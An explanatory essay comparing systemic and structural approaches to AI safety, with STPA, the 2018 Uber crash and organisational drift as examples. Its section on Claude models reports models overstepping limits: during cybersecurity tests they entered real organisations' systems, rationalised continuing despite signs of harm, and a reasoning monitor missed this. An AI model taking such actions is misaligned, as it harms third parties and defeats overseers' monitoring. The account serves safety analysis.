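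Technical work can affect several of these factors at once. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, software that flags unusual inputs or behaviour. A better detector reduces false alarms, makes inspections cheaper, automates part of the reporting of problems, and lowers the cost of safety for whoever builds the next system. Researchers can improve a detector without knowing which accident it will prevent.

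Competition and incentives are also central to the structural perspective, but Hendrycks and Mazeika treat them as two factors among many and place them at different levels. Competitive pressure that leads a company to undervalue safety is an "operational" risk, as is the theft of a model, while an arms race between states is an "institutional and societal" one. This division shows that a safety manager could address the company's problem but not the arms race. The connection between the two levels is less clear, although a company may neglect safety because its government wants to win the race.

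The list of factors comes from research on other dangerous technologies, and Hendrycks and Mazeika don't estimate how much each factor matters for AI. Safety culture may well be as important in an AI company as in a nuclear plant, but nuclear plants have fairly stable designs and decades of operating experience, whereas an AI company may replace its main product several times a year.

### How STPA finds an unsafe control action

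Leveson turned her view of safety into a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts use it to look for an unsafe control action, which is something a controller does, or fails to do, that can lead to a hazard. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried the method on three AI systems. One was a Dutch project to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before doctors suspect it. In simplified form, the analysis goes as follows:

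1. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. The losses include a baby's death or injury, but also wasted time and a breach of patients' privacy. One hazardous condition is a model that performs worse than it should.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. On paper, the algorithm only advises the doctor. If the hospital requires doctors to use its alerts, however, the algorithm constrains their decisions and the analysts draw it as a controller.
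3. They go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act too early or too late, or stop at the wrong time. Here, the algorithm might raise a false alarm and mislead the doctor.
4. They ask how this could end in a loss. For example, a doctor who doesn't understand the reason for an alarm could order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis.

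A natural safety requirement would be for each alarm to include the reasons it was raised. An engineer focused only on the algorithm's accuracy might never think of this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component works properly.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) also applies STPA to tools that use a language model to help with hazard analysis. The unsafe actions it identifies include emailing a report with unresolved errors, which is a fault in the software and procedures around the model.

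*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive requirements for advanced AI, including that safeguards must at all times match or exceed what a deployed model can do. This requirement is hard to satisfy because a model's abilities can change. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and new uses can outpace the safeguards, a problem that analysts of machines with fixed abilities don't usually have to consider. They also found that AI has no fixed place in the control diagram, since the same assistant can be a tool in one office and effectively direct people's work in another.

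Rismani and colleagues studied whether analysts could apply STPA to AI and what it would help them notice. Their three cases, a sepsis alert, an automatic insulin pump and an image generator, give good reason to think that analysts can apply it to very different systems. It would take a different kind of study to find out whether hospitals and companies that use STPA have fewer accidents.

### Cyberdefence, better judgement and cooperation

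The systemic safety research programme is much narrower than the list of contributing factors. Hendrycks and colleagues defined it in 2021 as research that applies machine learning to hazards around a system that could decisively cause it to fail or be misdirected. A new law or a better safety culture would reduce systemic hazards, but neither falls within the programme because neither is an application of machine learning.

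The 2021 agenda proposed work on cybersecurity and on better decisions by political and military leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues called the list incomplete and mentioned two possible additions: tools that help regulators audit AI, and the use of machine learning to help people cooperate. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika made cooperation a full research direction and left auditing tools off their list.

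The more direct purpose of cyberdefence work is to protect AI systems, since even a well-designed system becomes dangerous if an intruder steals it or takes control of it. The other purpose is to prevent AI from making attacks on power grids and other infrastructure cheap and common. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that such attacks could cause conflict between great powers, which would then have more reason to develop devastating new weapons. That argument has several uncertain steps, so the case for protecting AI systems seems stronger.

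The proposed tools would detect intruders and malicious programs, predict the next phase of an attack, and repair insecure code. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to avoid building tools that attackers could easily adopt. They favour threat detectors, for instance, over automated penetration testers, which probe a network for ways to break in.

During the Cold War, nuclear weapons worked reliably, but misunderstandings and political turbulence still brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Hendrycks and colleagues cited this history in proposing two kinds of tool to help leaders make decisions in future crises. One would forecast political and military events, and researchers could test it on past events by giving it only the information available beforehand. The other would advise leaders by finding similar historical cases, listing options and raising questions they had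 overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on accurate forecasts, or take greater risks because of them.

Cooperative AI research aims to build AI systems that work well with people and with one another. One aim is to escape bad equilibria, which are situations that are bad for everyone but nobody can improve by acting alone. For example, two companies may both want to test their products for longer, but each would fall behind if it did so alone. Researchers might train AI agents to return favours and help strangers, or build reputation systems that show which agents keep their promises. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hope that cooperating AI systems could restrain one that seeks power for itself. This direction is the closest to the concerns of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because one agent behaving better makes little difference in a bad equilibrium.

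Hendrycks and Mazeika gave each direction one to three points for importance, neglect and tractability (how much progress extra work would bring), and called these rough estimates:

| Direction | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Better judgement for leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The most important direction is therefore also the least tractable. A companion forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote explains some of the scores. Security can keep powerful AI away from reckless groups, but these groups may build their own. Better judgement would help people deploy AI wisely, but would not solve any of the fundamental problems of AI safety. Cooperative AI is aimed most directly at existential risk, but researchers found it especially hard to study several agents that each make long series of decisions.

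At least one score is out of date, because cyberdefence no longer looks neglected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

The forum post also lists criticisms without necessarily endorsing them. One is that security would not help much if an advanced AI system is unsafe no matter who controls it. This is plausible for a system that nobody can control, but much less so for one that reliably obeys whoever runs it.

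Another criticism is that prediction may be the essence of intelligence, in which case better forecasting tools would speed up AI in general. An unintended advance of this kind is called a capabilities externality. Because of this risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika called the work on leaders' judgement tentative. Cooperative AI has a similar problem, because training an agent on cooperative games may only make it better at games. The forum post suggests giving agents a lasting disposition to cooperate instead.

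### From "External Safety" to "Systemic Safety"

Hendrycks and colleagues originally called the programme "External Safety". They still used that name in the third version of their 2021 paper, where they wrote that the safety of the "external context" affects how people handle machine learning systems. A later version changed these terms to "Systemic Safety" and "larger context", but otherwise kept the same definition and two main research directions.

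"Systemic" probably fits the ideas better than "external". "External" suggests a boundary around the model, with some dangers outside it, whereas Leveson would treat the model as one part of a larger system. But the research did not become more systemic when its name changed. An intrusion detection program is the same under either name, and researchers can build one without drawing a control structure.

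One small difference between the versions does concern the research. The third version suggests using machine learning to generate unexpected inputs to programs, a common way to find security flaws. The later version omits this suggestion, which is consistent with the paper's preference for clearly defensive tools, since attackers can use the same technique.

### The AI race as a structural cause

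Hendrycks returned to these dangers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a paper for the general public. The paper divides the sources of catastrophe into four categories, each with a different kind of cause, and describes the cause of the AI race as "environmental/structural".

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Example | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
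| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Restricted access to dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies automate warfare to keep up with rivals | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A company leaks a dangerous model by mistake | Audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
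| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI system pursues a flawed objective to an extreme | Technical research on control |

The description of the AI race is close to the structural perspective, because competitive pressure could drive companies and states to deploy unsafe AI even though this is in nobody's interest. The example of automated warfare also resembles the worry about autonomous weapons in the 2019 essay, since accidents could escalate before anyone had time to intervene.

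The scheme splits up what Hendrycks and Mazeika had called systemic hazards a year earlier. It classes competition as structural but puts poor safety culture under organisational risks, whose causes are accidental. This hides a connection between them, because competition may weaken a company's safety culture. If managers cancel a safety test to beat a rival to market and the model then leaks, the leak has both a structural and an accidental cause.

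The remedies for the race also differ from those in the 2021 agenda. They are regulation, international coordination and public control, which are tasks for governments, rather than technical tools such as better cyberattack detectors. This does not necessarily reflect a change of mind, since the earlier papers left policy to others and this one was for a wide audience. But it does suggest a view of technical tools as only part of the answer to competition.

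### Three meanings of "systemic"

In "systemic safety", "systemic" refers to dangers that come from an AI model's surroundings, such as a badly protected network or a leader who panics in a crisis. Bengio and colleagues instead use "systemic risks" for those that widely used AI poses to its surroundings, even if no model fails. These include job losses and threats to human autonomy, such as a loss of critical thinking in people who rely on AI. The European Union's AI Act judges systemic risk by how much damage a model might do, whether or not that damage comes from poor management or from millions of people using the model.

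If a thief stole an AI model from a poorly protected laboratory and used it to create a biological weapon, Hendrycks and colleagues would count the poor protection as a systemic hazard. Bengio and colleagues would classify the attack as malicious use rather than a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a model capable of harm on that scale could pose a systemic risk even if the laboratory were perfectly secure.

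None of the three meanings of "systemic" is the same as "structural". The gradual loss of jobs comes closest to fitting both terms, because Bengio and colleagues count it as a systemic risk and it might continue much as before if one employer stopped using AI. But a laboratory's poor security can be a systemic hazard for Hendrycks and colleagues even if the laboratory's director could fix it in a week, in which case it fails the one-agent test.

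### Whether anyone is in charge

A control structure may seem to assume that someone is in charge. That assumption fits an airline, whose managers answer to a regulator that can ground its aircraft, better than it fits rival states, which have no authority above them.

AI may also weaken the controls that do exist. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after a book by Leveson, applies the control structure to the danger that people lose control of AI. Its author used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for work on this danger at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. The essay warns that a capable AI system could act on any level of the hierarchy above it, for example by spreading propaganda, lobbying lawmakers or sabotaging research. Safety standards can also take years to develop and may lag behind the technology, as Leveson noted, and few technologies change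 as quickly as AI.

The best reply is that Leveson never required a single authority. In the passages the essay quotes, she asks only that responsibility for safety be spread appropriately across the whole system. She would rather have companies take responsibility themselves, with governments stepping in where companies are unwilling or unable. Control can also come from an organisation's culture or from the physical design of a machine. On this view, a control diagram shows who constrains whom and is useful even if nobody is at the top. For instance, an analyst who drew a diagram of two nuclear powers might find that each can threaten the other but has little reliable information about the other's intentions. This would be a reason to set up a hotline or exchange inspectors, which the two powers could do without a world government.

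The reply is less convincing when everyone already knows what is missing. Suppose all AI companies would be safer with a common testing standard, but the first to adopt it would lose customers to the rest. STPA could identify the missing constraint and specify what it should require, but the companies would accept it only if someone changed their incentives.

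## Two incidents explained by both frameworks

In 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as their main example of an apparent accident with structural causes. Nine months after their essay, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents but does not assign blame, published its final report. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a second-by-second record of what the car's software did and a long account of how Uber ran its tests.

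### The crash in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. A Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software approached at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
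| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and waits one second before reacting |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

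Every time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop at that rate. Braking could still have made the impact less severe, but the software braked hard only if it could avoid a collision. Otherwise it relied on the operator. It also waited one second before any emergency action, in case of a false alarm, and gave the operator no warning when that second began.

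The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which the agency attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle tests.

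### The essay's account and the final report

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

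The final report supports the first part of this account. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency brake, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a crash dummy also found that the brake would stop the car in time or slow it greatly.

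The essay was less accurate about the software, which detected an object in good time but never recognised it as a pedestrian. Poor perception and the missing brake therefore both contributed, but the essay treated blaming the car's "brittle" vision as an early mistake that later investigations had corrected.

The NTSB also gave different reasons for Uber's choices. Uber and Volvo said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. Uber said it added the one-second delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. Neither the agency's findings nor its analysis of Uber's safety culture mentions competitors or the chief executive.

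The essay may still be right about motives, since an engineer can worry both that false alarms are dangerous and that they look bad. The technical obstacle was also solvable, since Uber removed it after the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on the brake commands. But the claim that market pressure led Uber to disable the brake rests on earlier press reports, and the official investigation did not confirm it.

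The evidence for a trade-off between safety and the amount of testing is better. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then removed a safeguard by giving both jobs to one person, a change Uber described as an operational decision that allowed it to run more test cars. This doesn't show whether a rival's progress prompted the decision.

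### Four explanations of the crash

Viewed as an accident, the crash happened because an AI system behaved in a way that nobody wanted, and the remedy is better engineering. Uber changed its software so that it remembered an object's earlier positions and expected people to cross anywhere. In the company's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. These valuable changes corrected the weaknesses that this crash had revealed, but an experimental system is likely to have others. The car had also reported no sensor or system fault that night, and the delay before braking worked as Uber had designed it.

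The accident explanation can also focus on the operator. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB treated the operator's loss of attention as inevitable and then named her as the probable cause anyway. The objection has some merit, because the agency itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. But she had chosen to watch television, so it seems reasonable to hold her responsible and also to expect the company to plan for such behaviour.

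The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company's role. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019). His view is close to the essay's argument about causal chains.

An explanation based on incentives starts with the fact that Uber's way of testing gave it more test cars per operator and carried little risk from regulators. There were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test them. Developers could voluntarily report their safety measures to the federal road safety regulator, but only 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB's report, whereas 62 had permits to test in California.

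The remedy is to change the rules for every developer. The NTSB recommended that the federal regulator make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. It also wanted Arizona to require each company to submit an application explaining how it would deal with inattentive operators. These measures would be useful whether or not Uber's engineers were worried about competitors. By the one-agent test, the crash itself was not a structural risk, because either Uber or the operator could have prevented it. The risk that one of several dozen developers would eventually kill someone on a public road fits the definition of a structural risk better.

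A third explanation is that there were systemic hazards in Uber's organisation. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the ten months to February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators who had broken the rules on phone use, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash.

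Uber's remedy was mainly to reorganise the company. It created a separate safety department, hired experienced safety managers and put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Only the camera system resembles the technical tools in the systemic safety research programme. The other changes address contributing factors that Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise but that a machine learning researcher can do little about.

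Finally, one can group the remedies by the term of the risk equation they affect. If the hazard is a test car that can't predict where pedestrians will walk, better software reduces it. Uber reduced exposure by restricting its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and Tempe reduced it by putting rocks in place of a decorative brick path on the central reservation that had looked like a walkway. Softer bumpers would reduce the vulnerability of anyone the car hit.

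Some measures affect more than one term of the equation. Uber lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which makes a collision both less likely and less harmful. The equation is useful for finding remedies like this, including cheap ones that the other explanations leave out, such as the rocks. It doesn't explain why Uber had removed so many safeguards at once.

### Claude models in real systems

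In 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic runs such tests before releasing a model to learn what it can do, so it leaves out the safeguards that would normally block an attack. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

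An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its engineers had invented a name for a fictional company without noticing that it matched a real website.

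Considered as accidents, the incidents could be the fault of the test environment or of the models. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they had reached were simulated. Two months later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said it should not have relied so much on the models' statements. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

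Researchers reran the most serious incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, after editing the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. This makes the incident look less like a mistake and more like misalignment as Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper defines it, which requires a system to cause harm knowingly. The result is not conclusive, because other evidence about what the model internally represented was weak.

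The remedy for faults in a model is better training and testing. Anthropic added tests of the same behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that a model cannot solve without leaving its assigned targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at such an exercise. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The incidents are harder to explain by incentives, because the available accounts contain little about them. Irregular mentions that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, but it doesn't name this as a cause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that by the spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, but it did not attribute this pace to competition. It suspected that flaws in these environments, some of which rewarded cheating, had contributed to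 the incidents. In a later assessment, it found that biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which complicates this explanation.

An analyst can still recommend common rules for all such tests, partly because several AI developers used the same supplier. Both companies called for shared standards. According to Irregular, the test with the mistaken name affected a few of its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore described the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, not four independent model failures. The shared supplier explains how one error could spread, but the models didn't all respond to it in the same way. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the situation.

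The systemic hazards are easier to identify. Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by other companies. The new remedies include checking before every test that the environment is isolated, stating which systems a model may access, and monitoring runs as they happen.

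In the risk equation, the hazard was a capable model with instructions to attack and no safeguards. The open connection created the exposure, and weak security made some outside organisations vulnerable. Better alignment, isolated test environments and ordinary security would each reduce one term. But the terms were not independent, and a second layer of defence adds little if the same error defeats both layers. Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

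Uber removed safeguards to avoid interference between two systems, and Anthropic removed them to measure accurately what its models could do. Uber then relied heavily on a human operator and Anthropic on an isolated network, but neither company checked its remaining safeguard well enough. The NTSB concluded that the danger of removing one of Uber's layers of protection depended on how well the others worked, and the same applies to Anthropic.

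### Organisational drift

Research on organisational drift examines how competent organisations come to accept weaker safeguards. Its central idea, the normalisation of deviance, comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the departure as normal.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind such drift and illustrates them with three disasters. Two of the mechanisms, pressure to produce, which discourages caution, and past success, which creates false assurance, were present before the *Challenger* launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. When engineers argued the night before the launch that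 cold weather could make the seals fail, they had to prove that flying was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

The third mechanism is "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff had become used to handling small faults without reporting or analysing them. When a valve stuck open in 1979, the operators faced confusing readings that their training had not covered, and part of the reactor core melted.

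The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, as with the 737 MAX. Boeing gradually gave a flight-control program more power while letting it depend on a single sensor, and each change passed an assessment. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the US aviation regulator, whose managers sometimes overruled their own engineers.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar lesson from a wider range of disasters. (AUC is a common measure of model performance.) It argues that people often knew about the danger in advance, but social, political and economic conditions kept organisations from acting on it. One of its cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. Confidence in the machine's design led operators and regulators to discount early incidents.

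*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* stresses that the people who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe, whereas Kroll and colleagues stress that others knew about the risk. Both can be true in a large organisation, but the remedies differ. Better reporting will help if managers never hear of a danger, but if they hear of it and have reasons to discount it, someone outside their chain of command needs the power to stop the work.

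*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* discusses three disasters and cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in all five industries it covered, from oil to healthcare. This makes it more plausible that AI companies have these dynamics too, but an industry can have them and still have few disasters.

The idea is also difficult to apply to AI because NASA and Boeing drifted away from mature standards, whereas AI companies are young and have few standards to drift from. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* treats this as an additional danger, because whatever the industry currently does becomes the norm. That worry is reasonable, but never having had adequate safeguards is a different problem from gradual decline.

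The Uber crash fits this second description better. The company's self-driving unit was about three years old and had never had a proper safety plan, and Arizona had little oversight that could erode. The clearest example of structural secrecy is that supervisors seldom watched the video recordings. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which may have given the company false assurance, but the NTSB did not find that this record led it to remove the second operator.

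The Claude incidents are an even weaker example of normalised deviance. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, so they could not have regarded it as normal. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, which helps explain why nobody saw them. A better example comes from Anthropic's training process, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

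Drift is also not inevitable. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those environments. It would not have stopped to look for these flaws if it had fully accepted them as normal.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recommends safety teams that can halt a release without their managers' approval, and outside investigators, modelled on the NTSB, whose access doesn't depend on a developer's cooperation. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigate the 2026 incidents with wide access to records and staff. This is a step towards that kind of investigation, but METR's access depends on a contract with the company it is investigating, whereas the NTSB has a mandate from Congress.

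Kroll and colleagues also criticise AI safety research for answering technical problems with more technology, such as better benchmarks and filters. The criticism partly applies to the systemic safety research programme, which mostly develops technical tools.

### Two accounts of cause

Both frameworks would treat "an operator looked at a phone" and "someone left a connection open" as incomplete explanations, but they differ on which causes to examine next.

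| | Structural perspective (2019) | Systemic safety (2021 and 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Model of cause | Incentives and surroundings push many agents towards risky choices | Hazards and contributing factors interact, often without a single root cause |
| Direction of effect | From surroundings to AI, and from AI to surroundings | By definition, from surroundings to AI |
| Who can act | Mainly governments, courts and groups of companies or states | Mainly machine learning researchers, with help from companies and regulators |
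| Typical remedy | Regulation, liability, shared norms | Cyberdefence, tools for better decisions, cooperative AI |

The frameworks seem to differ most clearly in the direction of effect. Both incidents fit the 2021 definition of systemic safety, which covers hazards around an AI system that could make it fail or lead people to misdirect it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also concerned with AI that works properly but damages its surroundings, for example by eroding privacy, and protecting the AI system would not prevent that harm.

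But this difference is much smaller in the work that followed the definition. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika published a list of hazards from advanced AI that includes "enfeeblement", in which people hand so many tasks to machines that they lose the skills to govern themselves. It also includes "eroded epistemics", in which AI-generated persuasion and disinformation make it harder for a society to reason together. Enfeeblement in particular doesn't require the AI to fail, since people have more reason to rely on a system that works well. Even the 2021 agenda included cyberdefence partly because AI might make attacks on infrastructure cheap, which is an effect of AI on its surroundings.

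The Uber crash shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The NTSB cited research showing that people become worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Reliable automation can therefore weaken the human supervision it depends on. The AI system affects the operator, whose attention in turn affects the system's safety, so an analyst who looked in only one direction would miss part of the effect.

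The two frameworks therefore overlap on which harms matter, and differ more in how they explain them. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe enfeeblement as a hazard that researchers should anticipate. A structural analyst would also ask why people keep delegating tasks when they can see the danger, perhaps because anyone who stops would fall behind. In Uber's case, Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach might lead to a better attention monitor, and a structural approach to a rule requiring every company to pay for a second operator.

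## What each framework asks of AI safety researchers

The two frameworks lead to different advice about who should work on AI safety and what they should do. A machine learning researcher could build an attention monitor, but a rule about second operators needs a regulator, and probably also someone who understands why companies would try to avoid it. Neither the 2019 essay nor the 2021 agenda presents the advice as a formal argument, but numbering the steps in the reasoning makes it easier to see which are doubtful.

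### The argument for systemic safety research

The reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, together with a condition that Hendrycks spelled out in 2022, runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system's surroundings can decisively cause it to fail, or let people misdirect it.
2. Machine learning tools can improve those surroundings.
3. Technical researchers are well placed to build such tools.
4. They can do so with few capabilities externalities, so the work does little to advance AI in general.
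5. Therefore, some technical researchers should work on systemic safety.

The conclusion requires only that some researchers do this work, and most could still do something else. To reject it, a critic has to deny one of the premises or argue that every such researcher would do more good in another area.

An AI system's surroundings can make it fail. In the Claude incidents, an open internet connection turned a test into a real intrusion. The UK government gave a similar reason for funding this kind of research in 2024, when it wrote in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* that the risks of AI depend on both the models and the systems and infrastructure around them.

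It is less clear how much of this matters for the worst catastrophes. Part of the case for cyberdefence is that attacks on infrastructure could provoke a conflict between great powers. The 2022 forum post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, lists criticisms of each research area, including the criticism that if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to be a large one either. On this view, researchers might need to protect particular AI models, but better security in general would not be useful. This objection is convincing only to someone who cares about nothing except existential risk. A war that killed a hundred million people would be reason enough to secure power grids, even if humanity were certain to recover.

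Most of the other criticisms in the post are about whether the tools would help. Some critics of forecasting tools cite Nassim Taleb, who argues that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more vulnerable to rare, extreme events. Testing whether a program can foresee such events would also require decades of historical data. Critics of cyberdefence research want funders to begin with exploratory grants and to strongly discourage "gain-of-function" work, which makes attacks more powerful.

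Cooperative AI has a more basic problem, because the abilities that let AI agents cooperate may also let them collude. Suppose several retailers use AI agents to set prices and arrange deliveries. Agents that can build trust might share lorries and save fuel, but they might also agree to keep prices high. Hendrycks proposes developing traits that help cooperation more than collusion. A disposition to help strangers is valuable in a large, open group but of little use to a cartel, which must exclude outsiders. Honesty also makes collusion harder, because colluders often depend on secrecy and lies.

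This answer is plausible for dispositions, but it works less well for reputation systems, which Hendrycks also proposes, because cartel members need to know who keeps their promises, just as traders in an honest market do.

Another objection is that cooperation connects agents more closely, so one failure can spread to many of them. In the flash crash of 2010, connected trading algorithms quickly passed on a disturbance, even though they were not cooperating. It is therefore safer to say that some machine learning tools can improve an AI system's surroundings, and to check this for each tool.

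### Whether technical researchers are the right people

Hendrycks and colleagues were cautious about their approach. They acknowledged the limitations of "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as though technology alone could solve them, and wrote only that technical researchers "should consider" using their skills on hazards in the setting where AI is deployed. They were writing for technical readers, so they had good reason to choose problems those readers could work on, but this doesn't show that technical researchers are better placed than safety managers or regulators to reduce systemic hazards.

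*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced AI into three types: those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where new AI safety practices conflict with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. It also identifies who is best placed to solve each problem, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or outside evaluators.

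Technical researchers are needed where there is no technical consensus, but they can do less where organisations neglect an agreed practice. For example, developers can already publish a "model card", a short document on a model's intended uses and limitations. Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption is uneven and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A researcher could write software that drafts such a list, but a company that doesn't want to publish its model's weaknesses might still leave the list out of its model card.

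The Uber crash is further evidence of this, since most of Uber's remedies were changes to staffing and management. Technical researchers are therefore well placed to build the tools, but often not to get organisations to use them. This is enough to support the conclusion that some technical researchers should work on systemic safety.

### Capabilities externalities as a test for research

Safety research that speeds up AI in general may leave less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Hendrycks therefore asks of every research area how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much progress on the problem would help AI in general. Extra safety researchers may add little if general progress would do much to shrink the problem anyway, and they may do harm if their work would greatly advance AI in general.

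The difference between truthful and honest AI shows how the test works. A truthful model gives correct answers, so training for truthfulness partly means adding to the model's knowledge. An honest model's answers only have to match its beliefs. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle is honest but not truthful if that date matches its beliefs. Hendrycks recommends work on honesty because it is easier to separate from general ability. The separation is imperfect, since a good lie detector might uncover hidden knowledge that researchers could use to make the model more capable.

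Work on cyberdefence and forecasting tools is fairly easy to keep separate from general AI ability. Hendrycks describes much of this work as engineering that applies existing models without improving the general models they are built on. However, the post advises discouraging forecasting research if it starts to contribute to general abilities, such as reasoning or doing research. Cooperative AI is harder to keep separate from general ability.

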